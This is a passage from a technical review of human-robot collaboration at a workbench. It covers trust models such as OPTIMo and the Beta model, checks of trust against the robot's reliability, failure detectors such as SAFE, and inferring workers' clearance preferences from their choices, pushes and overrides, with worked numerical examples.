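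Each person supplied only 15 real comparisons, so some of these reversals may be chance. If an indicator agrees with a worker's choice in 11 of 15 cases, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. But some reversals could plausibly reflect real differences between people. One person may look closely at the beaker because they no longer need to watch the arm, and another because they expect a spill.

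An indicator's average accuracy can hide the workers for whom it is usually wrong. Suppose that looking away from the robot arm correctly indicates trust 80% of the time for seven workers in ten, but only 20% of the time for the other three, who look away when the arm makes them uncomfortable. Across the crew, the indicator is right 62% of the time and appears mildly useful, but for those three workers, a monitor using it would usually show trust rising when their trust was falling.

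The usual correction for individual differences is to compare each person's readings with their own resting value. Rindfuss and colleagues subtracted the resting value from later readings or divided by it, among other methods. This accounts for people whose pulse is always fast or whose skin is always dry, but it cannot correct an indicator that moves in the opposite direction for a particular person.

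Learning whether an indicator rises or falls with a particular person's trust requires labels from that person. A worker who gives ten slider answers per shift needs ten shifts to supply a hundred, and the indicator's meaning may change as a novice becomes an expert. Visitors supply no labels, so the monitor can at best use reactions that vary less in meaning, such as suddenly pulling back as the gripper approaches. Even these are evidence of alarm at that moment, not of how much the person trusts the robot.

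## Tracking trust over time and comparing it with the robot's reliability

A monitor can also estimate trust from the record of what the robot did, without a sensor on the worker's body. Trust in the arm probably rises a little when the worker sees several clean handovers and falls when the worker sees a dropped part. Models of this kind update a running estimate of trust after each event, and some also correct it when the worker gives a rating or overrides the arm. The same record gives the robot's reliability, which the monitor needs to judge whether the worker trusts the arm too much.

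### OPTIMo

OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, follows the trust of a person who supervises a robot and sometimes takes over from it. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, treats trust as a hidden state, a number between 0 and 1 that nobody can observe directly, and computes a probability for each value it might have. The model divides time into windows of a few seconds. In window $k$ it first predicts trust from the robot's performance $p_k$, which is 1 when the robot works normally and 0 when it fails:

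$$t_k \approx t_{k-1} + \omega_b + \omega_p\,p_k + \omega_d\,(p_k - p_{k-1})$$

It then corrects the prediction using what the person did. An override suggests that trust is low or falling, unless the person had another reason to take over, such as sending the robot to a new target. The person can also press a button to report that their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and occasionally rates their trust on a scale.

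The weights $\omega$ are fitted separately for each person. For one participant, with 3-second windows, they were −0.0089, 0.0153 and 0.0029, so each normal window raised trust by 0.0064, a first failed window lowered it by 0.0118, and each further failed window lowered it by 0.0089. A minute of failure would lower this person's trust by about 0.18, and a minute of normal work would restore 0.13.

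Xu tested the model on 21 robotics researchers who supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads and coastlines. They rated their trust after each of ten short sessions. Xu fitted the model to the first five sessions and predicted the ratings for the other five. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.16 with 3-second windows and 0.12 with 150-second windows. A simple regression pooled across all participants had an error of 0.14, lower than the model's with 3-second windows, but it used a measure of the drone's performance that is rarely available in ordinary operation.

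The predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of the participants. The test is strict, because with five ratings per person a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to reach the 10% significance level that Xu used. A more serious problem for the bench is that overrides indicated these people's trust much better than the drone's failures did. Workers who stop the arm once in a hundred reaches provide few overrides for correcting OPTIMo's predictions.

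### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a simpler model that needs only the robot's successes and failures once it has been fitted to a person. It describes trust by a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each success adds $w_s$ to $\alpha$ and each failure adds $w_f$ to $\beta$. After $n_s$ successes and $n_f$ failures, the predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

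$$\hat t = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \alpha_0 + n_s w_s, \qquad \beta = \beta_0 + n_f w_f$$

Suppose a new worker at the bench starts with a success count of 6 and a failure count of 4, a mean trust of 0.60, and that each success adds 1 to the first count and each failure adds 3 to the second. Eight successes raise the mean to 14/18, or 0.78. Adding one failure lowers it to 14/21, or 0.67, and the arm then needs another 11 successes to get back to 0.78. The order of these nine outcomes doesn't change the final value, because the formula uses only the counts. Trust ends at 0.67 whether the failure comes first and drops it from 0.60 to 0.46, or comes last and drops it from 0.78.

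Over many handovers the starting values stop mattering. For a robot that succeeds with probability $r$, trust settles at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

With these weights and an arm that succeeds 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.75. The worker's trust would stay 0.15 below the success rate for as long as they worked together, even if the worker knew that rate exactly. The formula also implies that people who weigh failures more heavily than successes, as most of Guo and Yang's participants did, cannot keep overtrusting a robot if they see all its failures. Lasting overtrust would then need another cause, such as failures that nobody notices.

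Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people, who each completed 100 trials in about an hour with four simulated drones that looked for threats. They estimated each person's weights from the other 38 people's data and that person's first ten ratings, then gave the model one new rating every ten trials. The model's typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for an older regression model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. But they ran OPTIMo without overrides, which removed its best source of information. They also left out the simplest baseline, repeating the person's last rating, which would do well for anyone whose trust has levelled off.

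The error rose from 0.059 when people gave a rating every two trials to 0.085 when they gave one every 25. The sliders at the bench supply a rating every 30 handovers on average.

Some people did not fit the model. Guo and Yang call those whose trust swung widely "oscillators" and those whose trust stayed low throughout "disbelievers". For such workers, a count of the robot's successes is a poor guide to their trust, and the monitor should rely on their ratings and actions instead.

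The model also needs a definition of success, and people may disagree about it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), people searched buildings for armed attackers, and a robot advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending it took about 15 seconds, but people who met an attacker without it lost health points. The study's version of the Beta model counts the advice as a success only if following it turned out at least as well as ignoring it, given how that person weighs time against health. So the same advice can raise one person's trust and lower another's. At the bench, a slow, wide delivery might count as a success for a cautious worker and a failure for a hurried one.

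### When the order and size of errors matter

The order of events probably affects people's trust more than it affects the Beta model's estimates. Pagliarani and colleagues cite experiments in which trust fell as soon as a robot became less reliable, and others in which trust depended on the size and order of the errors, particularly near the end of an interaction. Xu refers to the peak-end rule from psychology, according to which people judge an experience mainly by its most extreme and most recent moments.

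*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) presents a trust model that accounts for the order of events, built for a planner that uses people's trust to choose the robot's actions. Trust after each event is a linear function of trust before it, with a different function for a success, a failure and an intervention. A failure reduces trust more when the person trusts the robot more. In the experiments, people cleared a table with a robot arm, 201 of them in simulation and 20 with a real robot.

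The table compares four ways of updating trust from 0.60 after eight successes and one failure. The numbers in the second and third rows are illustrative.

| Update rule | Failure first | Failure last |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Beta model in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shrink by 10% before each event | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Linear model in which a success closes a tenth of the gap to 0.95 and a failure removes 30% of trust | 0.72 | 0.56 |
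| OPTIMo's prediction step, with the weights given earlier and one window per event | 0.642 | 0.639 |

OPTIMo's prediction step hardly distinguishes the two orders, although it includes the change in performance. The later recovery cancels each fall in performance, so only the state of the last window affects the prediction. Order affects the trust estimate mainly through the person's overrides and ratings.

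The severity of a failure is easier to account for. Dropping a part on a worker's foot should count more than having to offer it twice, so a builder can give each kind of failure its own weight and fit the weights to slider ratings collected soon afterwards. Serious failures are rare, though, so their weights may be estimated from only two or three events per worker.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

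Pagliarani and colleagues recommend comparing trust with the robot's reliability using three tests from Lee and See's work on trust in automation: calibration, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how far trust changes when the robot's capability changes. Specificity is whether trust is tied to the right function, mode and moment.

Suppose the arm at the bench also pours hardener into cups of resin. It succeeds in 90% of handovers but only 60% of pours. When a pour fails, the arm has usually dispensed the wrong amount. A failed handover usually just requires a second attempt. The worker's trust is 0.85 for both tasks.

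| | Handovers | Pours |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's trust | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Trust minus success rate | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| Likely result | A few unnecessary tugs | Bad mixtures go unchecked |

Only the gap between trust and reliability for pours is dangerous, and averaging across tasks hides it. With 300 handovers and 30 pours in a shift, the arm succeeds in 87% of tasks, so a monitor with one overall score would report that the worker slightly undertrusts the arm.

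This worker's trust also has poor resolution, since it stays the same while the success rate differs by 30 points. Specificity can fail even when trust responds to a change in capability. For example, a run of bad pours might lower the worker's trust in pours to 0.60 and in handovers to 0.62, even though the robot's handovers are as reliable as before.

The gap for pours may have arisen because people missed most of the failures. Under the Beta model with the weights used earlier, someone who saw every failed pour would settle at a trust of 0.33, while someone who noticed only one failed pour in seven and took the rest for successes would settle at 0.85. If so, the remedy is to make the failures visible, for example by weighing each cup.

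Subtracting a success rate from a trust rating makes sense only if both are on the same scale, and a slider from "no trust" to "complete trust" doesn't measure success rates. Pagliarani and colleagues propose asking people to estimate the robot's actual limits, including its success rate, and reporting overestimates and underestimates separately. At the bench, people could be asked how many of the next 20 pours will come out right. An answer of 17 would be an estimated success rate of 0.85.

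### Estimating the robot's reliability

The simplest estimate of reliability is the logged success rate for each task, with an interval that shows how uncertain it is. For a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ attempts, the 95% Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

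If the robot succeeds in 270 of 300 handovers in one shift, the interval for its success rate is 86% to 93%. If it succeeds in 18 of 30 pours, the interval is 42% to 75%. Even if the true rate for pours were 75%, the worker's estimate would be 10 points too high, so the monitor can flag the gap after a single shift. These intervals assume that failures are independent. If failures occur in runs, for example because a gripper pad is worn, the true uncertainty is greater.

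The log also has to record what the arm would have done without help. If the worker catches a loose part or corrects a pour, the task succeeds even though the arm failed. Counting such rescues as successes would make the arm look most reliable when it works with the most careful workers.

A success rate describes the average attempt, and the next one may be harder. This matters most for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed in up to 80% to 90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only 30% to 60% of attempts at new ones. Researchers have therefore built failure detectors, which estimate during an attempt whether it is going wrong.

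*SAFE*, one of these detectors, reads the values in the last layer of the robot's network, because the researchers found that they drift into the same region when an attempt is failing, even across different tasks. At each step, a small second network turns these values into a number between 0 and 1, and the running total is the failure score. Training requires only a success or failure label for each whole attempt.

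To set the alarm threshold, the researchers ran the detector on successful attempts and recorded how the score changed over time. They then used conformal prediction to calculate a time-varying threshold that the score of a new successful attempt stays below throughout with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This limits false alarms if new attempts resemble those used for calibration, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

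In simulation, *SAFE* had an average AUC of 81.4 on the tasks used in training and 78.0 on new ones, where guessing scores 50. The best alternative averaged 73.9 on new tasks. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision, so it could run at the bench while the arm moves. On a real arm with 13 tasks, it did about as well as the best alternatives or better. The AUC uses the detector's highest score in the whole attempt, so it does not show how early the warning comes. Because the score accumulates and failing attempts often take longer, a builder should also check that the detector predicts failure better than elapsed time alone.

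A failure score is not a probability of failure, and the same alarm means different things for different tasks. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 78 corresponds to catching about 42% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The bench's success rates then give the following:

| | Handovers | Pours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure before the attempt | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of failure after an alarm | 32% | 74% |
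| Chance of success if no alarm sounds | 93% | 70% |

A pour is less reliable than the worker believes, even when the detector raises no alarm. The monitor should combine the detector's output with the success rate for each task, and should never treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that trust is justified.

The thresholds can also fail when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested *SAFE* with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. They improved it by adding deliberately altered scenes and instructions to its training and calibration data. On a real arm running one policy, this raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.67. They calculated AUC differently, so these figures are not comparable with those above. With another policy on the same arm, the improved detector scored 0.54 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed failures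 and false alarms. The original scored 0.41, and always predicting failure scored 0.73. F1 favours constant alarms when most attempts fail, but the result is still a reason to test a detector at the bench before installing it.

Collecting failures for training may be unsafe or too slow. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) needs only a few successful attempts. It raises an alarm when the camera images look unfamiliar and the policy's generated actions are also widely scattered. Unfamiliar images alone don't trigger an alarm, because the policy may cope with a changed scene, such as a moved tray. Sentinel, the monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), needs only successful attempts and a description of the task. It checks whether successive plans are consistent and uses a vision-language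 model to check whether the task is progressing.

Other recent work focuses on timing. *FailureSpot* (2026) aims to mark the moment when an attempt starts to go wrong, which would help a builder match a failure to the worker's reaction. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the risk of a proposed action, so a warning could reach the decision gate before the robot moves.

### Drift over weeks and months

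A user's trust may match a robot's reliability at first but later stop matching it. Pagliarani and colleagues describe how a learned policy may change while the user still pictures it as it was during the first demonstrations, and how hardware may wear out while uneventful use increases the user's confidence. Undertrust can also persist, because someone who expects little of a robot rarely uses it and so never discovers what it can do. For example, a worker who had stopped using the robot to pour wouldn't notice if an update raised its success rate for pours to 90%.

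The monitor should start a new log whenever the software, gripper or type of part changes, and keep the old results for comparison, because a combined log can hide a change in reliability. Suppose the arm has made 6,000 handovers over 20 shifts with a 90% success rate, and a software update then cuts the rate to 70%. After 100 more handovers, the combined log still shows 89.7%, while a new log started at the update shows 70%, with an interval of 60% to 78%. A worker who still expects 85 successes in 100 has gone from undertrusting the arm by 5 points to overtrusting it by 15.

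The Beta model's trust estimate has the same problem. With the earlier weights, the estimate is 0.75 after those 20 shifts, and a full shift at the lower success rate reduces it only to 0.73. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shrink by 1% before each handover, the estimate falls to 0.45 over the same shift. Guo and Yang assume that the robot's ability stays constant, so their data cannot show which version is closer to how people react. A trust rating soon after each update would help determine which version fits a particular worker.

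Little evidence covers the weeks or months over which such drift would happen. The data behind both OPTIMo and the Beta model came from short experiments, and Pagliarani and colleagues support their account of overtrust with a theoretical paper rather than workplace measurements. The account is plausible, but none of this evidence shows how quickly workers' attention fades or how many stay attentive.

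A builder can check the tug record for drift. Suppose a worker skipped the tug for 60% of parts in the first week and skips it for 95% after three months, while the success rate has stayed at 90%. The worker might have become complacent, or might have learned to recognise a good grip by sight. Comparing how often they tug in the 20 handovers before each failure and in the 20 after it helps to distinguish these explanations. If the worker used to tug more often after a failure and no longer does, they have either stopped noticing failures or stopped adjusting to them. Asking them about the most recent failure can show which.

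## Estimating during work whether the robot acts on the person's preferences

A worker can know where the arm is going, trust its grip, and still dislike how close it passes. The installer decided how many seconds the planner may use for extra clearance. The worker would choose a different trade-off between time and clearance, but has probably never put a number on it. The monitor cannot observe this preferred trade-off directly, so it has to infer it from what the worker does, such as letting a pass go ahead, stopping it or pushing the arm away.

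### From acts to weights

Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The software starts from a person's behaviour and searches for the reward that the person seems to be pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and the software searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible.

The first step is to list the features, which are measurable properties of a motion that the person might care about. Suppose the arm can pass the worker quickly at 1.10 m, or take a second longer and pass at 1.40 m. The features are clearance and time, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two:

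$$R_w = -w\,c - (1-w)\,s$$

Here $c$ is the clearance given up, in units of 0.3 m, $s$ is the extra time in seconds, and $w$ is the weight on clearance. The close pass scores $-w$ and the wide pass scores $-(1-w)$. A worker with a weight of 0.8 would wait up to four seconds for the extra 0.3 m, and one with a weight of 0.2 would wait up to a quarter of a second. These two weights serve as the hypotheses "prefers clearance" and "prefers speed".

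The second step is a rule that links reward to choice. People usually pick the option they value more, but not always, so the probability of picking the close pass is

$$q = \frac{e^{\kappa R_w(\text{close})}}{e^{\kappa R_w(\text{close})} + e^{\kappa R_w(\text{wide})}}$$

This model has the same form as the observer model for predictability, but here the rationality $\kappa$ sets how consistently people act on their weights. At $\kappa = 2.3$, a worker who prefers speed picks the close pass with probability 0.8, and one who prefers clearance picks it with probability 0.2.

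In the last step, the software applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed act under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Simpler methods return only the weights that fit best, but a few acts are rarely enough to determine the weights, so it is useful to keep a probability for every candidate. A real monitor would consider many values of $w$, but two are enough to show how the method works.

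The monitor can then report the probability that the worker would prefer a different motion to the arm's current one. The alternatives include only motions that the distance rule permits, however strongly the worker prefers speed.

### What it means when the worker allows a pass

Suppose the screen announces a fast, close pass, and the worker can let it go ahead or press a button for the slow, wide one. The worker may let it go ahead because they like it, or because they trust the robot's choice and give it no further thought. The model used by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, allows for both. With trust $t$ between 0 and 1, which can come from the sliders or from a running estimate such as the Beta model's,

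$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1-t)\,q, \qquad P(\text{refuse}) = (1-t)(1-q)$$

The person goes along with the robot with probability $t$ whatever they prefer, and otherwise chooses according to their own weights. If both hypotheses start at 0.50, a single act has these effects:

| What the worker does with the close pass | Probability if they prefer speed | Probability if they prefer clearance | "Prefers clearance" afterwards |
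|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, trust 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Accepts, trust 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Refuses, trust 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Accepts, trust 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

A refusal is equally strong evidence at trust levels of 0.6 and 0.9, because the factor $1-t$ cancels. An acceptance is weak evidence at 0.6 and almost worthless at 0.9, so it takes between four and five acceptances to offset one refusal at 0.6 and about 22 at 0.9. Refusals also become rarer as trust grows. A worker who prefers clearance and has a trust of 0.9 would allow ten close passes in a row 43% of the time.

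Software that leaves out trust will treat silence as far stronger evidence that the person likes the motion than it is. After ten accepted passes, the probability of "prefers clearance" is 0.35 if the software uses a trust of 0.9 and 0.05 if it uses 0.6. Without the trust term, it is about one in a million. The same error can occur even with the trust term, because $t$ stands for every reason to accept the robot's motion other than liking it, including a tight production target.

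### Two experiments with a robot that adapts

Bhat and Shi tested whether acting on the inferred weights helps. They used the simulated building search described earlier, in which a robot gives advice and people weigh health against time. The participants, all students, each completed three missions of 40 sites, one with each version of the robot. The first version kept fixed weights. The second learned the person's weights but used them only to predict that person's trust and choices. The third also adopted those weights as its own.

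In the first experiment, with 30 people, learning started from a prior fitted to data from earlier participants. In the second, with 24 people, it started with every weight equally likely.

| Average over participants | Fixed weights | Learns but does not adapt | Learns and adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prior: trust, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good prior: intended reliance, 1 to 7 | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
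| Uninformed prior: trust, 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Uninformed prior: intended reliance, 1 to 7 | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Uninformed prior: recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

Adapting raised trust and intended reliance and lowered frustration when the robot started with the uninformed prior. Learning the weights without acting on them had almost no effect. When the robot started with the good prior, adapting did not raise trust, and people said they would rely on the adapting robot less than on the one with fixed weights. Bhat and Shi tentatively suggest that even its small adjustments made it seem less predictable. Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment.

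The fixed weights did well when they suited the population, which may be the more useful result for someone building such a robot. Averages from a dozen similar workers could give most of the benefit before any personal learning starts. However, these participants were unusually alike, and most cared more about health than time, so personal learning would probably help more in a mixed workforce. Counting the recommendations followed also makes the robot look better, because people are more likely to agree with a robot that recommends what they already wanted.

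This game differs greatly from work at a bench. The robot gave advice on a yes-or-no decision and never moved near anyone's body, and a bad recommendation lost the person only points or game time. In the simulations by Bhat and colleagues, mismatched weights did little harm to trust when threats were rare and much more when they were common. If that carries over to the bench, preferences about clearance should matter more for a sharp or hot part than for a foam block. Matching weights did not always help in the simulations. A very cautious robot earned little trust from an equally cautious person, because the robot planned for possible threats while the person judged it by the actual outcome. Similarly, a worker at the bench who was not going to move would see the robot's wide pass as wasted time.

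### Four kinds of evidence

Workers can reveal preferences in ways other than accepting or refusing. These differ in how much they show about what the worker wanted instead.

| Evidence | What it compares | How often the bench supplies it | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two motions | Both motions, side by side | At installation, then an occasional question | The worker may like neither |
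| Physical correction | The path the worker pushed the arm onto and the planned one | A few per shift at most | The push may change more than the worker intended |
| Timing of an override | The motion just before the stop and the motion earlier on | About three per shift | The worker may have been surprised, or doubted the grip |
| Face or brain response | Nothing; it only marks a moment | Continuously, with a camera or electrode cap | The reaction may have another cause |

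A direct choice is the clearest evidence of these because the worker has no recommendation to go along with. Choosing the wide pass once raises the probability that the worker prefers clearance from 0.50 to 0.80, and choosing the close pass once lowers it to 0.20. A series of questions can also show how much waiting time the worker would accept for more clearance. If a worker would wait one second but not three seconds for the extra 0.3 m, the weight on clearance lies between 0.5 and 0.75.

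Questions take up working time, so the robot should ask about what is still unclear. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes identifying the features that earlier teaching left unclear and directing people's attention to them when they compare motions. These features are hard to identify. For example, someone who guides the arm with clearances of 1.1 m, then 1.6 m, then 1.3 m may not care about clearance, or may have been concentrating on keeping a tray level.

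The method of Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, gives each feature its own rationality to separate these two cases:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the value of a feature, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how carefully they attended to it while demonstrating. If either $\theta_i$ or $\beta_i$ is close to zero, the feature varies freely, so the software cannot tell from the demonstrations alone which one is the cause. It therefore compares the variation with that of simulated demonstrators who do or do not pursue the feature. The robot then names the unclear feature and asks for new demonstrations that account for it.

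Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm that carried a mug past a laptop and a person. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The behaviour got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. The differences are statistically clear but small. Merker and colleagues arranged for the robot to name the right feature every time, which a robot at work would not always do.

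A push on the arm is a partial demonstration. In the scheme set out by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the software bends the planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wanted. In the simplest version, the weights then shift by the difference in features:

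$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,\big(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}\big)$$

A higher weight makes the robot avoid a feature more. Suppose the feature is how far the pass falls short of 1.5 m, with a current weight of 0.5 and a step size $\alpha$ of 1. If a worker pushes the arm from 1.10 m out to 1.30 m, the shortfall drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and the weight rises to 0.7. The arm replans immediately and keeps farther away for the rest of the reach. A push is therefore much more informative than a stop, which shows only that the worker wanted something else.

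The timing of an intervention also gives information about a person's preferences. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm doing pick-and-place work. One model learned from how people corrected the arm, assuming that each point on the corrected path was better than the matching point on the original path. A second learned from when they corrected it, assuming that the person found the motion steadily worse until they stepped in. The first model better inferred where the person wanted the object to go. The second better predicted the time left until the intervention, with an average error of 0.94 seconds in the tests used to choose the models, compared with 1.18 seconds for the first. Using both together worked about as well for people who were not in the training data.

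Every motion in the data ended in a correction, so the forecast predicts when a person will step in, not whether they will. It is therefore not an early warning of overrides. At a bench where workers stop one reach in a hundred, predicting whether they will step in is harder than predicting when. The study also tested only whether the models could recover the target location, not a trade-off such as speed against clearance, and nobody has yet used the learned values to steer a robot.

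Facial expressions and brain signals would require no effort from the worker but would provide very little evidence. Facial expressions did barely better than guessing in the quiz study. The EEG detector tested by Yu and colleagues did better, but it would catch only about 41% of a robot's wrong choices at a false-alarm rate of 10%, by the same bell-curve estimate used for the failure detector. If a worker objects to one pass in twenty, an alarm would raise the probability that they object to the current pass from 5% to about 18%. Even a correct alarm does not show which motion the worker would have preferred.

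### How the robot's competence changes the corrections

Methods that learn from overrides usually assume that people step in when the robot is about to go wrong and leave it alone otherwise. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 60 people, who each supervised a robot arm through 64 placements of coloured shapes. The arm would have succeeded without help in either 75% or 25% of attempts. Its motion was legible, direct, or designed to hide the goal.

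People left 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures uncorrected, compared with 2.8% of the competent robot's. They needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's good attempts and 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. When the motion was legible or direct, they also stepped in earlier with the competent robot, with about 15% of the path left, compared with 4% or 5% for the incompetent robot. The researchers had expected the opposite on all three measures because they thought people would give a trusted robot more leeway. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard.

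Legibility had no significant effect on how well people judged whether a correction was necessary, but it did affect the corrections themselves. Harder pushes tended to be slightly more precise, though with an incompetent robot this link was weaker for legible motion than for direct motion. The force of a push is therefore a poor guide to how precise the worker meant it to be.

However, the published rates are inconsistent. The incompetent robot would have failed in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those failures and corrected hardly any of the 16 good attempts, about a quarter of the attempts they left alone were failures. The same calculation for the competent robot gives about 1%. Wang and colleagues report 4% and 7%. The calculated and reported figures would roughly agree if the labels of the two conditions had been swapped in the analysis, and most of the findings would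 then match the original expectations. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is better evidence that competence affects corrections than of the direction of the effect.

A builder can find out the direction by asking workers at the bench about a random sample of the passes they did not override. The answer matters most after a software update. If overrides rise after the arm has improved, the workers' preferences may have changed, or they may have begun to expect more from it.

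### When no set of weights fits

All of these methods look for the best weights on a fixed list of features. If the worker cares about something that isn't on the list, the software will still return weights, but they will be wrong. At the bench, the worker may be stopping the arm because it carries a bracket with the sharp edge towards them, but the software can only attribute the stops to clearance or time.

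Bobu and colleagues detect this by estimating the person's rationality along with the weights. If some set of weights explains what the person does, those weights come out with a high rationality. If none does, the person looks almost random whichever weights the software tries. The robot raises a flag when, for every candidate set of weights, the most likely rationality falls below a threshold:

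$$\arg\max_{\beta}\; b(\beta \mid \theta) < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The candidate weights need a fixed overall size, because doubling them and halving the rationality would predict the same behaviour. In one example, a simulated person showed a robot how to keep a cup away from the person's body, but the robot's model included only efficiency, the table and a laptop. The software spread probability across all the weights at the lowest rationality, although the demonstration was perfect.

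A simple version of this test uses questions in which one option is better in both time and clearance. Suppose one pass is a second faster than the other and 0.3 m farther from the worker. Anyone who cares only about time and clearance should choose it, whatever their weights, and at a rationality of 2.3 they would do so 91% of the time. If the worker picks the worse pass in 8 of 20 such questions, the estimated rationality is only 0.4, whatever weights are assumed.

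Low rationality can also mean that the worker is tired or answering carelessly. Repeating some questions distinguishes the two explanations, because a careless worker will contradict their earlier answers, while a worker who objects to the sharp edge will reject the same motion each time.

For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate rationality from how efficiently the push produced its effect:

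$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

Here $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of directions in which a person can push, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on effort. If a push of strength 10 did what a push of 9 could have done, the difference between the squares is 19. If a push of 3 would have been enough, most of the actual push went into something the robot has no feature for. The difference is then 91, and the estimate is nearly five times lower.

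The software converts this estimate into a probability that the known features explain the push, using examples in which the researchers knew what people were trying to correct. It then multiplies the change in the weights by that probability. With a probability of 0.25, the push from 1.10 m to 1.30 m raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.55 instead of 0.7. In one case, a person pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's only feature was height above the table. Without this step, the robot learned a false preference about height and began to oscillate. With it, the robot mostly ignored the pushes but still did not learn to keep the cup upright.

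Overrides that continue after the robot has adapted are another sign. Suppose workers stopped 12 of 300 close passes and, after the arm switched to wide passes, 11 of 300. If the switch had halved the rate, 11 or more stops would occur only about 4% of the time, so clearance was probably not the main complaint. Weights that keep swinging are also a sign of this problem.

None of these checks is reliable from a single act. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot may explain one correction fairly well with the wrong features, and that this becomes more likely as the list of features grows. Only a varied set of corrections will eventually rule out every wrong explanation. A flag also shows only that something is missing. The robot still has to find out what, which a later section covers.

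### Preferences that change and people who disagree

Kim and colleagues mention differing preferences and missing features as reasons why preference-based methods cannot guarantee safety, but do not examine either. Both can look like low rationality in a pooled log, but they produce different patterns. Suppose half the crew prefers clearance and half prefers speed. Their answers will split evenly when a question trades one against the other, but when one pass is better on both, 91% of their answers will still favour it. A missing feature would disturb the answers to those easier questions too.

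The monitor needs to discount old evidence gradually so that it can follow changes in a worker's preferences. If it has reached a probability of 0.999 that a worker prefers clearance, it takes five refusals of the wide pass to bring that back to about a half. Mixing in 5% of the original 50:50 belief at the start of each shift lowers 0.999 to 0.974, so that three refusals are enough. If the monitor discounts evidence too fast, the arm changes its behaviour after every odd button press and could lose the predictability that Bhat and Shi's participants seem to have missed. Separate weights for clearly different situations also help, since a worker may want more room for hot parts even if their preferences haven't changed.

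When several people work at the bench, the simplest remedy is to keep a separate estimate for each of them, if the cell is allowed to record who is working. These estimates don't settle what the arm should do when it passes two workers at once, because which motion has the smallest total loss depends on the unit. Measured in seconds, the close pass gives the cautious worker a loss of 3 and the wide pass gives the hurried worker a loss of 0.75, so the wide pass is better. Measured in metres of clearance, the losses are 0.23 and 0.90, so the close pass is better. The weights describe each person's own trade-off and provide no common scale, so the workplace has to decide whose preference counts. Letting the more cautious person set the clearance is a reasonable default, because the arm is passing their body. This adds a second per part, or five minutes over a shift of 300 handovers.

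### Limits set by speech

A worker can also tell the robot what they want. This is quicker than having the robot infer it from a series of overrides, and the worker can mention something the robot's designers left out. In the system described in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a person tells a mobile robot to avoid something, such as a rug. A vision-language model finds the object in the camera image and adds its area to the places the robot must not enter. A safety filter then calculates the positions from which the robot could no longer avoid that area, and takes over before the robot reaches one.

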